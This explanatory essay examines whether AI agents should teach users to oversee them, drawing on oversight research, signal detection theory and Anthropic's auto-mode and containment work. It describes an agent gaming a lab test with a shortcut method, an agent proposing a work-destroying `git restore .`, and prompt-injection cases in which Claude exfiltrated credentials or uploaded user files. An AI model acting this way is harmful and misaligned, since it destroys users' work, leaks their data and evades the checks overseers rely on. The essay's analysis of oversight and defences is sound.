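# Should AI agents teach their users to supervise them?

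## What it takes to supervise an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to act for a person, such as by running commands, editing files, sending messages or filling in forms on websites. The person sets a goal and the agent works out the steps. Overseeing an agent means noticing when it is going wrong and being able to correct or stop it. Much of this falls to the user, who is often new to it. When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it assured users that they were "always in control", since the agent would ask permission before consequential actions and they could interrupt it at any time. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a field study for the research institute Data & Society, quote this as a neat summary of what people expect from human oversight. But a request for permission protects only a user who can tell a good action from a bad one.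 A teaching agent would deliberately build that ability, for example by explaining what it does, giving the user practice and feedback, and asking for confirmation less often as the user shows skill.

### A first session

Suppose a graduate student has a folder of analysis scripts, one of which has stopped working. The student installs a coding agent and asks it to find out why the script fails, fix it, and redraw the figures. The agent reads the files and proposes to install some missing packages, repair the script, run it, and save the new figures. The plan looks sensible, so the student approves it.

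Then the agent starts asking the student to approve each action before it takes it. It asks to install the packages and then to run the script, which fails. It asks to edit one line and run the script again, which fails in a different way. The eighth prompt is for `git restore .`, with a note that the agent would like a clean state before it tries another approach. Git keeps the history of the project's files, and this command overwrites every edited file in the folder with the version git last recorded. The student spent the morning rewriting two other scripts and has not recorded those edits, so approving the prompt would destroy them.

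To catch this, the student has to know what the command does, despite a name that suggests a rescue. The student also has to connect the command with a fact about the morning's work that the agent never asked about, and see that the repair doesn't require the command, because the agent could reverse its own one-line edit. The student then has to judge whether the damage would be permanent. Coding agents often have an undo feature, but Anthropic warns in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, that the rewind function reverses only the agent's direct file edits, not changes made by shell commands. Finally, the student needs a better answer than yes, such as telling the agent to record the edits first. None of this is advanced, but a user in the first week may not know any of it.

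Software can catch this particular mistake. Claude Code's "auto mode" blocks `git restore .` by default, along with force pushes, mass deletion of cloud storage and the printing of live credentials. Auto mode relies on an automatic check, a separate program or model that allows or blocks an agent's actions without asking the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on several plans would start in auto mode from August 2026, and the company has since extended the default to all plans. The student in the example must therefore have chosen the older mode, in which the agent asks. An automatic check leaves the user with less to do, but the user still has to decide on plans, and Anthropic advises people to review the agent's actions when the stakes for production systems are high.

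### The points of control

A permission prompt covers a single action, the smallest unit of an agent's work, and gives the user little information about what that action will lead to. Users see these prompts more often than any other control and refuse them the least. In Claude Code, they approve 97% of them.

Plan approval comes earlier and covers more. The user can accept the whole plan, change it or ask the agent to rethink it. In Claude Code, the user's response also sets how closely they will supervise the work that follows. One option leaves the remaining actions to the automatic check, and another has the user approve each edit. Plan approval would not have saved the student's scripts, because the agent decided on `git restore .` only after its first repair had failed, and no plan had mentioned it.

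Interruption lets the user stop the agent mid-task. To use it, the user has to watch the screen and follow what is happening while the agent keeps working. As Passi and Singh put it, a pause button doesn't help someone who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it.

That leaves review afterwards, when the user reads the result and perhaps the record of how the agent got there. The record can be very long. Passi and Singh cite a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, on a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words. But a user who reads only the result can miss a faulty method. In a computational biology laboratory where Passi and Singh did fieldwork, an agent had to compare the walking speed of fruit flies with a light on and off. The researchers' method was to average each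 fly's speeds and then average across flies. The agent instead used one heavily tracked fly to represent the group. That fly happened to be close to the group's true mean, so the answer passed the laboratory's test, and the team discovered the shortcut only when it traced the agent's steps.

Passi and Singh add another practice, steering, which means setting the agent's limits before it starts, such as which folders it may open or which services it may use. New users can get this wrong and see no sign of a problem. If a Claude Code user types "don't push" (do not upload my changes), the automatic check will block uploads, but Anthropic notes that this limit can disappear when the software condenses a long conversation. A rule written in the settings remains in effect.

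### Knowledge, observation, control and intervention

Passi and Singh derive four components of effective oversight from their fieldwork and earlier research. Knowledge is a realistic understanding of what the agent can do, how it tends to fail and what its controls are for. Observation means seeing and interpreting what the agent does, including intermediate steps. Control is the power to direct the agent, for instance by limiting its tools or forbidding some actions. Intervention means stepping in soon enough to pause, redirect, reverse or shut down the work. Passi and Singh argue that intervention depends on the other three, yet builders tend to provide it first because adding a confirmation prompt is easier than designing a usable account of what an agent has done.

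Teaching can help most with knowledge. The student could learn in a minute what `git restore .` does, and over some weeks learn to sense when this agent starts to improvise.

Users can be taught some of what observation requires. The lead researcher in the fly laboratory, faced with an automated analysis of leg movements, looks first at a plot of the left and right front legs. A walking fly's legs alternate, so two traces that rise and fall together mean that something has gone wrong. Anyone can learn that cue in a sentence, but somebody has to put the plot on the screen. Advice on where to look doesn't help if the agent shows its user only a scrolling log.

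Control depends mostly on the builder, who decides which settings exist, and on the employer, who decides who may change them. A lesson can only acquaint the user with the settings. Teaching can help somewhat with intervention, since practice can make a user quicker to object, but an employee who lacks the authority to halt a job, or ten minutes to read the record, gains little from it. Passi and Singh worry that such people become "moral crumple zones", who absorb the blame for failures that others shaped.

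The four components leave out motivation. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 research seminar, lists self-control and fitting intentions among the things an overseer needs, along with access to information and the power to act. The student might understand the eighth prompt on a quiet day but click through it on the day the figures are due. The report also notes that the EU's AI Act requires organisations that deploy high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with competence, training and authority, but does not require private end-users to oversee anything. In practice, a private user of an agent still has to supervise it, without the training the law requires for overseers in those organisations. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) observes that the benefits of training for overseers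 look inconsistent, so it is unclear how much training would help.

### Oversight as signal detection

Signal detection theory clarifies what it means for a user to become "better at oversight", a phrase that is otherwise ambiguous. Psychologists developed the theory for decisions under uncertain evidence, such as whether a faint tone sounded. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who check AI outputs, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) builds it into a general framework for oversight. In that framework, an overseer gathers cues until there is enough evidence to justify intervening. This can fail because a cue is unavailable, because the overseer doesn't notice it, or because the overseer misreads it. The morning's unrecorded edits were an unavailable cue, since nothing on the student's screen indicated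 them.

Two rates describe the result. The catch rate *H* is the share of wrong actions that the user stops. The false alarm rate *F* is the share of correct actions that the user wrongly stops. From these follow two measures, which Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give as

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Sensitivity, *d′*, measures how well the user tells wrong actions from good ones. The threshold, *c*, is how much evidence the user wants before objecting, so a user with a higher *c* objects less readily.

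Suppose two users both catch 60% of an agent's errors, but one wrongly stops 5% of the good actions and the other stops 40%. The first user's *d′* is 0.253 + 1.645, or about 1.9, and the second's is 0.253 + 0.253, or about 0.5. The table also shows what each would do over 1,000 actions if ten were wrong.

| | First user | Second user |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate *H* | 60% | 60% |
| False alarm rate *F* | 5% | 40% |
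| Sensitivity *d′* | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Threshold *c* | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Wrong actions stopped, of 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Good actions stopped, of 990 | about 50 | 396 |

If a stern warning raised the second user's catch rate to 80% only by lowering the threshold, *d′* would still be 0.5 and the user would be stopping about 63% of good actions. Few people would keep using an agent under those conditions. A user with the first user's sensitivity could reach the same catch rate while stopping only about 15% of good actions. Teaching should therefore raise sensitivity, not only suspicion. Gaube and colleagues' definition of the most demanding kind of oversight allows for this, since it requires reducing the risks that human intervention introduces as well as those that come from the AI.

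Nobody can measure this skill by testing users only on an agent's errors, because a user who refuses everything has a perfect catch rate. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes testing only one kind of case as a surprisingly common mistake in research. A fall in the catch rate is also ambiguous. In studies of long watches, it can reflect either lower sensitivity or a changed threshold, as Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond detection rate*.

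In their own experiment, Benk and Miller gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a certain theme was present. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation, which was right 70% of the time, and some got help exploring the evidence without a recommendation. Overall accuracy hardly differed between the groups. But people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to declare a theme present than people who worked alone, and knowing the subject well did not protect against this shift. Sensitivity did not differ reliably between the groups, though it rose in all of them between the ten practice trials, which came with feedback, and the ten test trials. Because every group got the feedback, it is unclear how much of the rise came from it. The participants were also judging word puzzles, not an agent's commands. Still, the results suggest that changing an interface can shift people's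 threshold without changing their sensitivity.

The measure *d′* assumes that the evidence for good and for bad actions follows two bell curves of equal width, and nobody knows whether that holds for shell commands. It can't be calculated without a correction when a user has caught every error or raised no false alarms, which happens easily in a short test. It also counts a misnamed file and a deleted database as one error each. A sensible user would object more readily when the damage would be permanent, so good teaching would also have to help users adjust their threshold for objecting to each action.

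### Why practice may not come by itself

The classic argument that users won't pick up all this through ordinary use comes from factory control rooms. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) considers operators who watch an automated process and take over when it fails. Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has only been monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. Yet taking over when something is wrong requires more skill than usual. Operators develop knowledge of the process only through use and feedback, so automation takes away practice they need. Classroom teaching mostly fails to stick without practical exercises. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, those that rarely need a person, may require the greatest investment in training.

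One danger is *automation complacency*, which means checking an automated system too little because it usually works. Plants tried to prevent it by making operators keep a log, but Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Users may approve an agent's permission prompts in the same way. The other danger is *deskilling*, which means losing a skill, or never gaining it, because a machine does the work. Bainbridge feared that the operators of the time were relying on skills from their years of manual control, which their successors would never have. The graduate student may already be in that position, having never repaired a script without help.

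The analogy between control rooms and AI agents is loose in places. A control room operator had to stay alert to a display on which almost nothing happened, whereas a permission prompt at least gets the user's attention. Bainbridge also makes a point that fits agents less neatly, which is that a person cannot check a machine's decisions one by one if the machine has the job because it decides better. The person can only judge at a higher level whether the decisions are acceptable. For a novice with a strong coding agent, that probably means learning to ask what an action would change and whether the task needs it, and relying on tests to check the code.

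Two more terms come from education. *Scaffolding* is temporary help that lets learners do what they cannot yet do alone. For example, an agent might add a line to the prompt for each risky command, saying which files the command would overwrite. *Fading* means withdrawing that help as the learner improves. The agent might later ask the user which files the command would overwrite, and eventually stop asking that question.

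### The proposal

People who want agents to teach during "early deployment" may mean a person's first weeks with an agent, or the first period in which anyone uses a new kind of agent. When only the user is new, other people already know how the agent fails, and the task is to pass that knowledge on. When the kind of agent is new, everyone is a beginner, including its makers, and no one can write the full course yet. Anthropic was still learning, for example, when it added whole categories to the list of blocked actions in later versions of Claude Code, including links to public sharing sites that carry private content in the address itself. A new user's skill can justify ending the early period and asking for fewer confirmations, but a new kind of agent needs a track record too.

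Stated as behaviour that an observer could check against the record of a session, a teaching agent would do the following with a new user:

- Before a consequential action, it says in a sentence or two what the action would change and whether the user can reverse it.
- It shows the user how to stop it, undo its work and restrict its access, and has the user try each of these once.
- On some actions it asks for the user's judgment before giving its own.
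- It tells the user afterwards which approvals and refusals were right, including refusals of actions that were fine.
- When it has made a mistake, it says so and points out the cue that would have revealed it.
- With the user's agreement, it now and then inserts a planted error, which is a known and harmless mistake that tests whether the user catches it, and discloses it straight afterwards. Bainbridge's caution applies here: operators stop trusting a system if someone artificially raises its rate of failure.
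- It asks for confirmation often at first and less often as the user's catch rate and false alarm rate improve, keeping separate account of different kinds of action.
- It lets the user shorten the lessons or turn them off.

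## Four positions on whether agents should teach

Researchers and companies that write about overseeing agents tend to defend parts of this proposal or alternatives to it, and their arguments fall into four positions: that the agent should teach; that automatic checks and limits on the agent's access should replace most of the user's reviewing; that people learn by using an agent, so it should stay out of their way; and that people need teaching, but from employers, developers or independent trainers. Some authors support more than one position. Anthropic, for instance, supplies much of the case for both automatic checks and staying out of the way.

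### The agent should teach

This position depends on five assumptions: some decisions about an agent's work have to stay with the user, users make those decisions badly without help, they can learn to make them better, the agent is well placed to teach them, and the lessons are less of a burden than the mistakes they prevent.

The best argument for leaving some decisions with the user is that an agent can't always tell what the user intends. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) point out in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that a request such as "fix this bug" leaves much unsaid. Whether an agent may delete every `.tmp` file in a folder depends on how the person uses that folder, and a more capable model can't recover information that nobody gave it. They cite an experiment in which letting agents ask clarifying questions raised success on underspecified tasks by up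 to 74%. They add that an attacker who can mislead an agent may also mislead a second model set to guard it, so neither model should make the final decision.

Another of their arguments has become less convincing. Wang and colleagues surveyed 21 agent products in April 2026 and found that 15 asked users to approve individual actions, while none relied on a model to check each action against the user's request. They took this as a sign that companies had learned from experience to rely on people. That August, Anthropic made a similar model-based check the default in Claude Code.

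The argument about intention still holds, but it doesn't require the agent to teach. In the case of the student with the broken script, Git could have shown that two other scripts had unrecorded edits, but only the student knew that those edits mattered. The student didn't know what `git restore .` does. The agent could have taught the student this, or it could have just asked whether the student wanted to keep the morning's changes to the other two scripts.

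Wang and colleagues lean towards asking users for clarification. They want software to look for ambiguities in a task and ask the user about them before the agent starts. They also propose asking for approval only when an action is risky, making permissions easy to revoke, and labelling data as trusted or untrusted, with finer labels as users gain expertise. None of these proposals requires the agent to teach users that expertise.

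Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that users decide badly without help and that the problem grows with use: "Oversight degrades the overseer". Like Bainbridge, they argue that the job deprives people of the practice it requires, since people who mostly approve things seldom look for evidence or doubt a claim. Their remedy is "cognitive scaffolding", support for the thinking that oversight demands, which they sort into six groups. Agent developers would supply some of it, and deployers, the organisations that put agents to work, would supply the rest.

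| Group | What it includes | Who would do it |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Users record their own view before seeing the agent's, choose whether to see its output at all, say what evidence would change their minds, or explicitly verify a consequential step | Developers |
| Decision design | Limits on what the agent may do without approval, review of related changes as one batch, machine checks of whatever needs no judgment | Developers |
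| Behavioural monitoring | Watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, for disagreements that become rarer, and for planted errors that the user misses | Developers, with deployers acting on the results |
| Trainings and exercises | Regular work without AI, practice in reading AI outputs sceptically, learning to notice one's own flagging attention | Deployers |
| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, rotation between tasks, shifts | Deployers |
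| Role design | Overseers who have the expertise and don't benefit from approving, and no targets that reward sheer output | Deployers |

A teaching agent would borrow several of these devices. Asking for users' views before showing them an answer reduces its influence on them. Mitchell and colleagues endorse planted errors, which they call canaries, and mention that an agent could adapt to how its user behaves. But they value these devices mainly for keeping overseers alert and revealing lapses in attention. When someone misses a canary, the employer can respond with a break, a change of task or retraining. Employers are also responsible for the courses, and nothing in the inventory has the agent tell users which of their approvals were right, or ask them less often as they improve. Mitchell and colleagues are also uneasy about monitoring. An employer can reuse data on how carefully people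 review to rate their performance, and people who know that their employer judges them by a number tend to focus on improving that number.

The idea that the agent itself could be a good tutor draws on research about children. Wood, Bruner and Ross (1976), in *The role of tutoring in problem solving*, introduced the term scaffolding to describe how a tutor helped a young child build a pyramid from wooden pieces, with the child doing most of the work. Rogoff (1990), in *Apprenticeship in Thinking*, lists what such a tutor does: gain the child's interest, cut the task down to steps the child can manage, keep the child working towards the goal, point out how an attempt differs from a good solution, control frustration and risk, and demonstrate.

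An agent could do most of this at the eighth prompt of the student's session. It could name the two files that the command would overwrite, and run `git status`, which lists unrecorded edits, to show how to check. It could also make a backup first, so that a wrong answer would not lose any work. A course would have to describe such a moment in advance, and the instructor wouldn't be there when it came. The agent is there every time, can usually explain what the command does, and can limit the harm from a beginner's mistakes by working on copies. Wood and colleagues also held that learners understand a solution before they can produce one. If so, oversight may be easier to teach than the work itself, because the user only has to recognise a bad command.

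Still, tutoring would be harder for an agent than for an adult helping a child with a puzzle. A tutor has to know what the learner already understands, and Pea (2004), in *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding*, describes a cycle in which the tutor assesses the learner, adjusts the help and assesses again, until the learner can manage alone. Tutoring software of the time attempted this for algebra and geometric proofs, but designers did not know how to do it for open-ended work such as scientific inquiry. An agent has more information, since it can read the user's questions and the record of approvals, but a click on "yes" reveals little about what the user understood. The user may also have to rely on the agent, the system they should be checking, to learn whether an approval was right, whereas a child can see whether the pyramid is finished.

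Nothing so far shows that people can learn to catch an agent's errors, and without that the position fails.

### Automatic checks and containment should replace most review

Anthropic's case for taking most decisions away from users starts with how users respond when asked. They approve nearly every permission prompt but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, which suggests that people judge an agent's strategy but approve its individual steps with little scrutiny. Many users also avoid the prompts, so without an automatic check, their agents' actions would often go unchecked. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, about half of the people using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed.

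In auto mode, a model called a classifier decides whether to allow or block an action. It checks for actions that are irreversible or destructive, or that reach outside the user's environment. When it blocks one, the agent usually finds another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software resumes asking the user for approval. Before a command that could discard unrecorded work, the classifier also receives git's list of changed files. The student's screen didn't show this cue, and the classifier can use it without anyone having to learn anything.

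Anthropic says that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested. In one experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of dangerous commands, while paid testers refused 13.6%. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures are weaker evidence than the experiment, because flagged sessions are not a random sample and people who approve each action may be doing different work. More importantly, Anthropic set out to compare auto mode with "an average user clicking through prompts", not with the better user that a teaching agent is meant to produce.

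Any check by a model will miss something, so Anthropic has put more engineering effort into containment, which means limiting what an agent can reach. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* contrasts two groups of users. Programmers using Claude Code can usually read a shell command, but people doing office work with Claude Cowork, a general-purpose agent, often can't. Anthropic's engineers say nobody should expect these office workers to judge `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;`, which deletes every file ending in `.tmp` in a folder and its subfolders. Cowork therefore runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can access little beyond the folder the user chose to share, so the protection doesn't depend on what the user knows.

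Skill also doesn't always help the people who have it. In an exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic emailed an employee a prompt and asked for help running it. The prompt read like routine instructions, but one step told Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The employee launched it, and Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 repeat runs. The engineers concluded that only limits on the environment would have stopped the theft, such as blocking the outgoing message regardless of anyone's intent. They also expect even technical users to find it harder to notice when an agent goes off track, as agents write more ambitious commands and work in groups. If they are right, lessons in reading shell commands train people for a kind of supervision that they will be less and less able to do.

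Containment also has gaps. An outside report showed that hidden instructions in a file could make Cowork upload a user's documents to an attacker's account through Anthropic's web address, which the software had to allow in order to work. Anthropic has since fixed this. Containment also does little to protect files inside the boundary, such as the student's scripts, which were in the folder the agent had to work on.

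The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a blog post on the new default, accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but notes that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. Willison worries less about accidental damage than about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent reads. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against its latest models in auto mode. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and doubts that any version of auto mode could stop an attack in which a software package includes instructions to fetch some model files before running the tests, using a tool that also steals data.

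The zero in the commissioned test is weaker evidence for automatic checks than it seems. With permission checks bypassed and no added safeguards, only 0.09% of the attacks on average succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so nearly all the resistance came from the models themselves. A well-taught user probably wouldn't catch Willison's malicious package either, since fetching files before a test is ordinary. Willison has responded by looking for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Doubts about automatic checks can therefore lead to tighter containment as easily as to teaching.

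A broader version of this position holds that users will not need to be vigilant once AI systems are well aligned, meaning that they reliably do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated such reliability, and that laws and safety frameworks require human oversight now. They also doubt that an agent flexible enough to serve many people could avoid failing some of them, because people's needs conflict.

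Mitchell and colleagues also don't trust training on people's preferences to protect oversight. People tend to prefer fluent, agreeable and confident answers, even when those answers make them less sceptical. If a developer trains an agent on the approvals of tired users, the agent learns to produce plans that tired users approve, which makes their later approvals even less informative. Mitchell and colleagues would use approvals in training only if someone audited those approvals against an independent measure of how well people are reviewing.

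This answers anyone who expects perfect agents, but Anthropic's argument holds as long as a check and a boundary prevent more harm than the user would, with fewer drawbacks. Users would still have to judge plans and say what they meant, so a supporter of teaching could settle for teaching those two skills.

### People learn by using agents, so agents should stay out of the way

Another position is that users matter but will learn to supervise agents by doing it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's models as agents, says that effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters" and doesn't require approving every action. Experienced users of Claude Code let it run without approvals more often than beginners do, but they also interrupt it more often. The researchers interpret this as a shift from approving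 steps to watching the work and stepping in. If people make that shift unaided, lessons may add little. The researchers caution that software is unusually easy to test, and that the shift may be slower in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

They advise policymakers against requiring people to approve every action, because such rules "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". They ask companies instead to give users a trustworthy view of what an agent is doing and simple ways to redirect it, and to train models to ask when they are unsure. When Claude Code stopped on its own, it was most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while only 11% of stops were to request approval. An agent that stays out of the way in this sense still asks the questions about intention that Wang and colleagues care about.

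Vorwerck (2026) observes in *Running auto mode in production*, a post for Anthropic, that reviewing every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or several run at once. Lessons would slow the work in the same way. If they took ten minutes a day for a user's first ten working days, they would take 100 minutes in all. The student would recover that time if the lessons saved one morning's edits, but someone who uses an agent to rename holiday photographs might never recover it.

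Users may also dislike being slowed down. Mitchell and colleagues concede that, based on early evidence, people may prefer systems that do nothing to curb overreliance. A developer whose agent teaches could lose customers to a competitor whose agent doesn't, and its teaching would no longer reach those customers.

Respect for adults' choices is another reason, besides preference, for agents not to require lessons. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes deciding what an agent may do as the user's most direct form of control over it. A user might let it read their calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation. An adult who understands the risks can reasonably choose speed over skill, and an agent that insists on teaching treats that choice as a mistake. This argument is weaker for beginners, who may turn lessons off without knowing what they are declining.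 It is weaker still when the agent can reach a company's customer records, because the people it might harm had no say in the user's choice.

Passi and Singh lend some support to the idea that people learn about agents by using them. When an agent finishes only 80% of a task, the user has to work out what the missing part means, and over time this can show users where failures are likely. But people can learn only from failures they notice. The agent that used one fruit fly to represent the whole group passed the laboratory's test, so a user who checked only the test result would have learned to trust it.

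Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines and autocomplete, so any loss of skill will be temporary. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent's user has to authorise actions within a plan already under way, which is much harder to follow. They cite reports from people who struggle to stay attentive, and a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They also argue that agents are improving too fast for cognitive science to keep up, and that some improvements make failures worse. In work they cite, strengthening models' reasoning also made the models more prone to errors such as inventing tools that don't exist.

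The contrast with search engines is persuasive, but the evidence is weak. Two of the reports are a blog post and an anonymous Reddit post, and writing an essay differs from overseeing an agent. These replies give reasons to think that adaptation could fail, but they don't settle whether it does.

### People need teaching, but from someone else

Passi and Singh object to treating oversight as the individual user's burden, so they address their recommendations to other people. They say companies that make agents should let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it. Companies should also offer controls for limiting an agent and explain clearly what each one does, so users don't have to learn by trial and error. And they should adapt what they display to the user and the task. An expert doing high-stakes work probably needs detailed records, while a novice may need alerts and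 simplified summaries.

Before adopting an agent, deployers should secure access to its records and the right to an independent review. They should decide in advance what counts as an incident, including results reached by an unsound method as well as security breaches. They should also specify who may halt an agent, withdraw its credentials or make it rerun a task, and give those people time, training and staff for this work as a recognised part of their job. Oversight should extend beyond the individual user to team reviews, organisation-wide audits and, in high-stakes fields, outside bodies such as regulators, funders or journals.

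Training is one of many measures in this position. The strongest reason to make employers responsible for it is that they can also give people the time and authority to supervise, which an agent's lessons can't. Mitchell and colleagues would have employers add breaks, rotation and regular practice without AI, and separate the person who oversees an agent from anyone who benefits when it gets approval. A private user can't separate those roles, since the student who wants the figures finished also decides whether the command is safe.

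Passi and Singh distrust agents as sources of information about themselves. An agent's account of why it acted can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect, and they call it "a poor, if not harmful, substitute" for reliable records. A lesson based on such an account would have the same faults. Unlike an independent trainer, the company behind the agent also has a commercial interest in users who approve.

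Another position is that users only need better tools, such as better explanations and fuller records. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, since several of their own proposals are tools. But they think that users need critical attention to make use of an explanation, and that heavy use of agents weakens this attention. Explanations can also lead people to trust a system more than they should. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that no interface fully cures the fatigue of a long session or makes up for a person who isn't equipped to oversee the system.

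This position is hard to apply to everyone. A freelancer or a pensioner booking a trip has no employer to arrange training. An independent course could help them, but it would need frequent updates as the software changed, and it would be over by the time they faced a real decision.

Giving novices alerts and summaries also involves a choice about whether to withdraw that support over time. Pea calls support that never fades distributed intelligence rather than scaffolding, because the person and the tool achieve together what the person doesn't do alone. In many activities that involve computers, support can't fade, because nobody could do them without the machine. A novice who always gets a summary may oversee an agent well enough with it and never learn to manage without it. That is acceptable if the summary is always available and nearly always right, and the same is true of an automatic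 check. People who want agents to teach in effect assume that neither condition will hold.

### Where the positions part

A company could combine parts of all four positions by running agents inside a boundary, checking each action automatically, training its staff to judge plans, and letting the agent teach those who want to learn more. How much weight each part deserves depends on several questions, some moral as well as factual.

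- Do repeated confirmations train attention or wear it out? If each prompt weakens attention to the next, an agent that starts by asking often will undermine its own lessons.
- Can people learn to catch a system's errors without also rejecting more of its good work? Supporters of teaching need an improvement that outlasts the lessons and extends to errors the lessons didn't cover. Without it, automatic checks win the argument for most actions.
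- Do an agent's explanations help users judge its actions, or do they mainly make users more willing to approve?
- Does ordinary use build the skill or erode it? The case for staying out of the way assumes that it builds the skill, while Mitchell and colleagues expect it to erode.
- Can software tell when a user is skilled enough to need fewer confirmations? An agent that withholds convenience until its user passes a test restricts an adult's choices, but one that gives way to a confident beginner may put other people at risk.
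- Who should do the teaching? The agent is at hand, an employer has authority, and an independent trainer has fewer conflicts of interest. It is also a question of fairness whether a company may sell an agent that needs supervision and leave the buyer to learn how to supervise it.
- Can a developer train a model to teach in this way, and verify that its users become better at oversight and not merely more confident?

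## Whether repeated confirmations train attention or wear it out

A teaching agent that asks for many confirmations at first and fewer later relies on users learning something by answering them. Users may instead develop *approval fatigue*, paying less attention as they answer many similar prompts. Anthropic has directly tested how well people catch a dangerous command among an agent's prompts. The participants did badly, and older research on security warnings helps explain why.

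### An experiment with 1,053 testers

To compare auto mode with manual review, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers thought they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

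The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and the automatic check blocked 937 (89%). The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the check did equally well throughout.

Fatigue could explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but not why five testers in six approved a dangerous command early on. The student with the broken script saw `git restore .` at only the eighth prompt. Perhaps the testers brought habits from their own work, didn't understand the commands, or didn't care what happened to a test environment.

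Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers refused. The other figures in the table are calculated by subtraction.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding human review to the check would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 (89.0%) to 943 (89.6%). The testers also tended to miss the same commands as the check. They refused 14.6% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed. If the two sets of misses had been unrelated, the testers should have caught about 16 of the 116 commands the check allowed, not 6. With so few refusals, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%, but even 11% is low.

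Teaching would add little to the check unless users caught more than 6 of the 116 commands it missed. If they caught half, the check and the users together would stop about 94.5% of all harmful commands, and the number getting through would fall from 110 to 58. That would be a real gain for anyone whose agent can reach a production database. But users would have to read the prompts for actions that the check was about to allow, nearly all of which would be harmless. Testers did worst at this kind of reviewing.

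### What the experiment leaves open

Anthropic sells Claude Code and had already decided that prompts were a problem, so an outside replication would be valuable. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose, and research on web browsers suggests that this matters. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) describes an earlier laboratory study in which 53% of participants clicked through a warning on a bank's website. Some were playing a role with a made-up password, and only 36% of those who used their own password clicked through. A programmer working on a real project might therefore do better than the testers, although the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more cautious.

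Each tester saw only one planted command, so the decline over a session comes from comparing different people. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when the command appeared. If the timing depended on the tester's pace, the people who had answered 50 prompts may have been fast clickers from the start, and some of the apparent fatigue would be a difference between careful and careless testers. With one command per person, we also can't tell whether someone who approved it, and then learned what it was, would catch the next one.

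Anthropic also doesn't report false alarms for either the testers or the check in this experiment, so readers can't calculate *d′*, which measures how well someone tells wrong actions from good ones. A tester who refused 14% of all prompts at random would, on average, have had the same catch rate as the group. It is also unclear whether the late fall came from lower sensitivity or a higher threshold for refusing. If the threshold rose, a reminder that dangerous commands do occur might help, but people who have stopped reading probably need fewer prompts.

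Since nobody had taught the testers, their result is a baseline for a teaching agent to beat.

### When people know there is something to find

A browser game gives a rough idea of how much it matters whether people expect threats. Players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock, knowing that some are threats. In scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, the game's developer analyses over 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions. The average player caught two thirds of the threats, about five times the testers' rate.

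The two figures aren't directly comparable. The players chose to play, many probably after a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, and one person could play many times. About 34% of the commands in the game were threats, whereas dangerous commands are rare in ordinary work. Still, the gap fits the idea that people find more when they expect to find something.

Players also raised false alarms while catching threats. Although 35.2% of players caught every threat, only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Players blocked `rm -rf dist/`, a routine way to clear out old build files, 45% of the time. Another group, 7% of players, approved every command.

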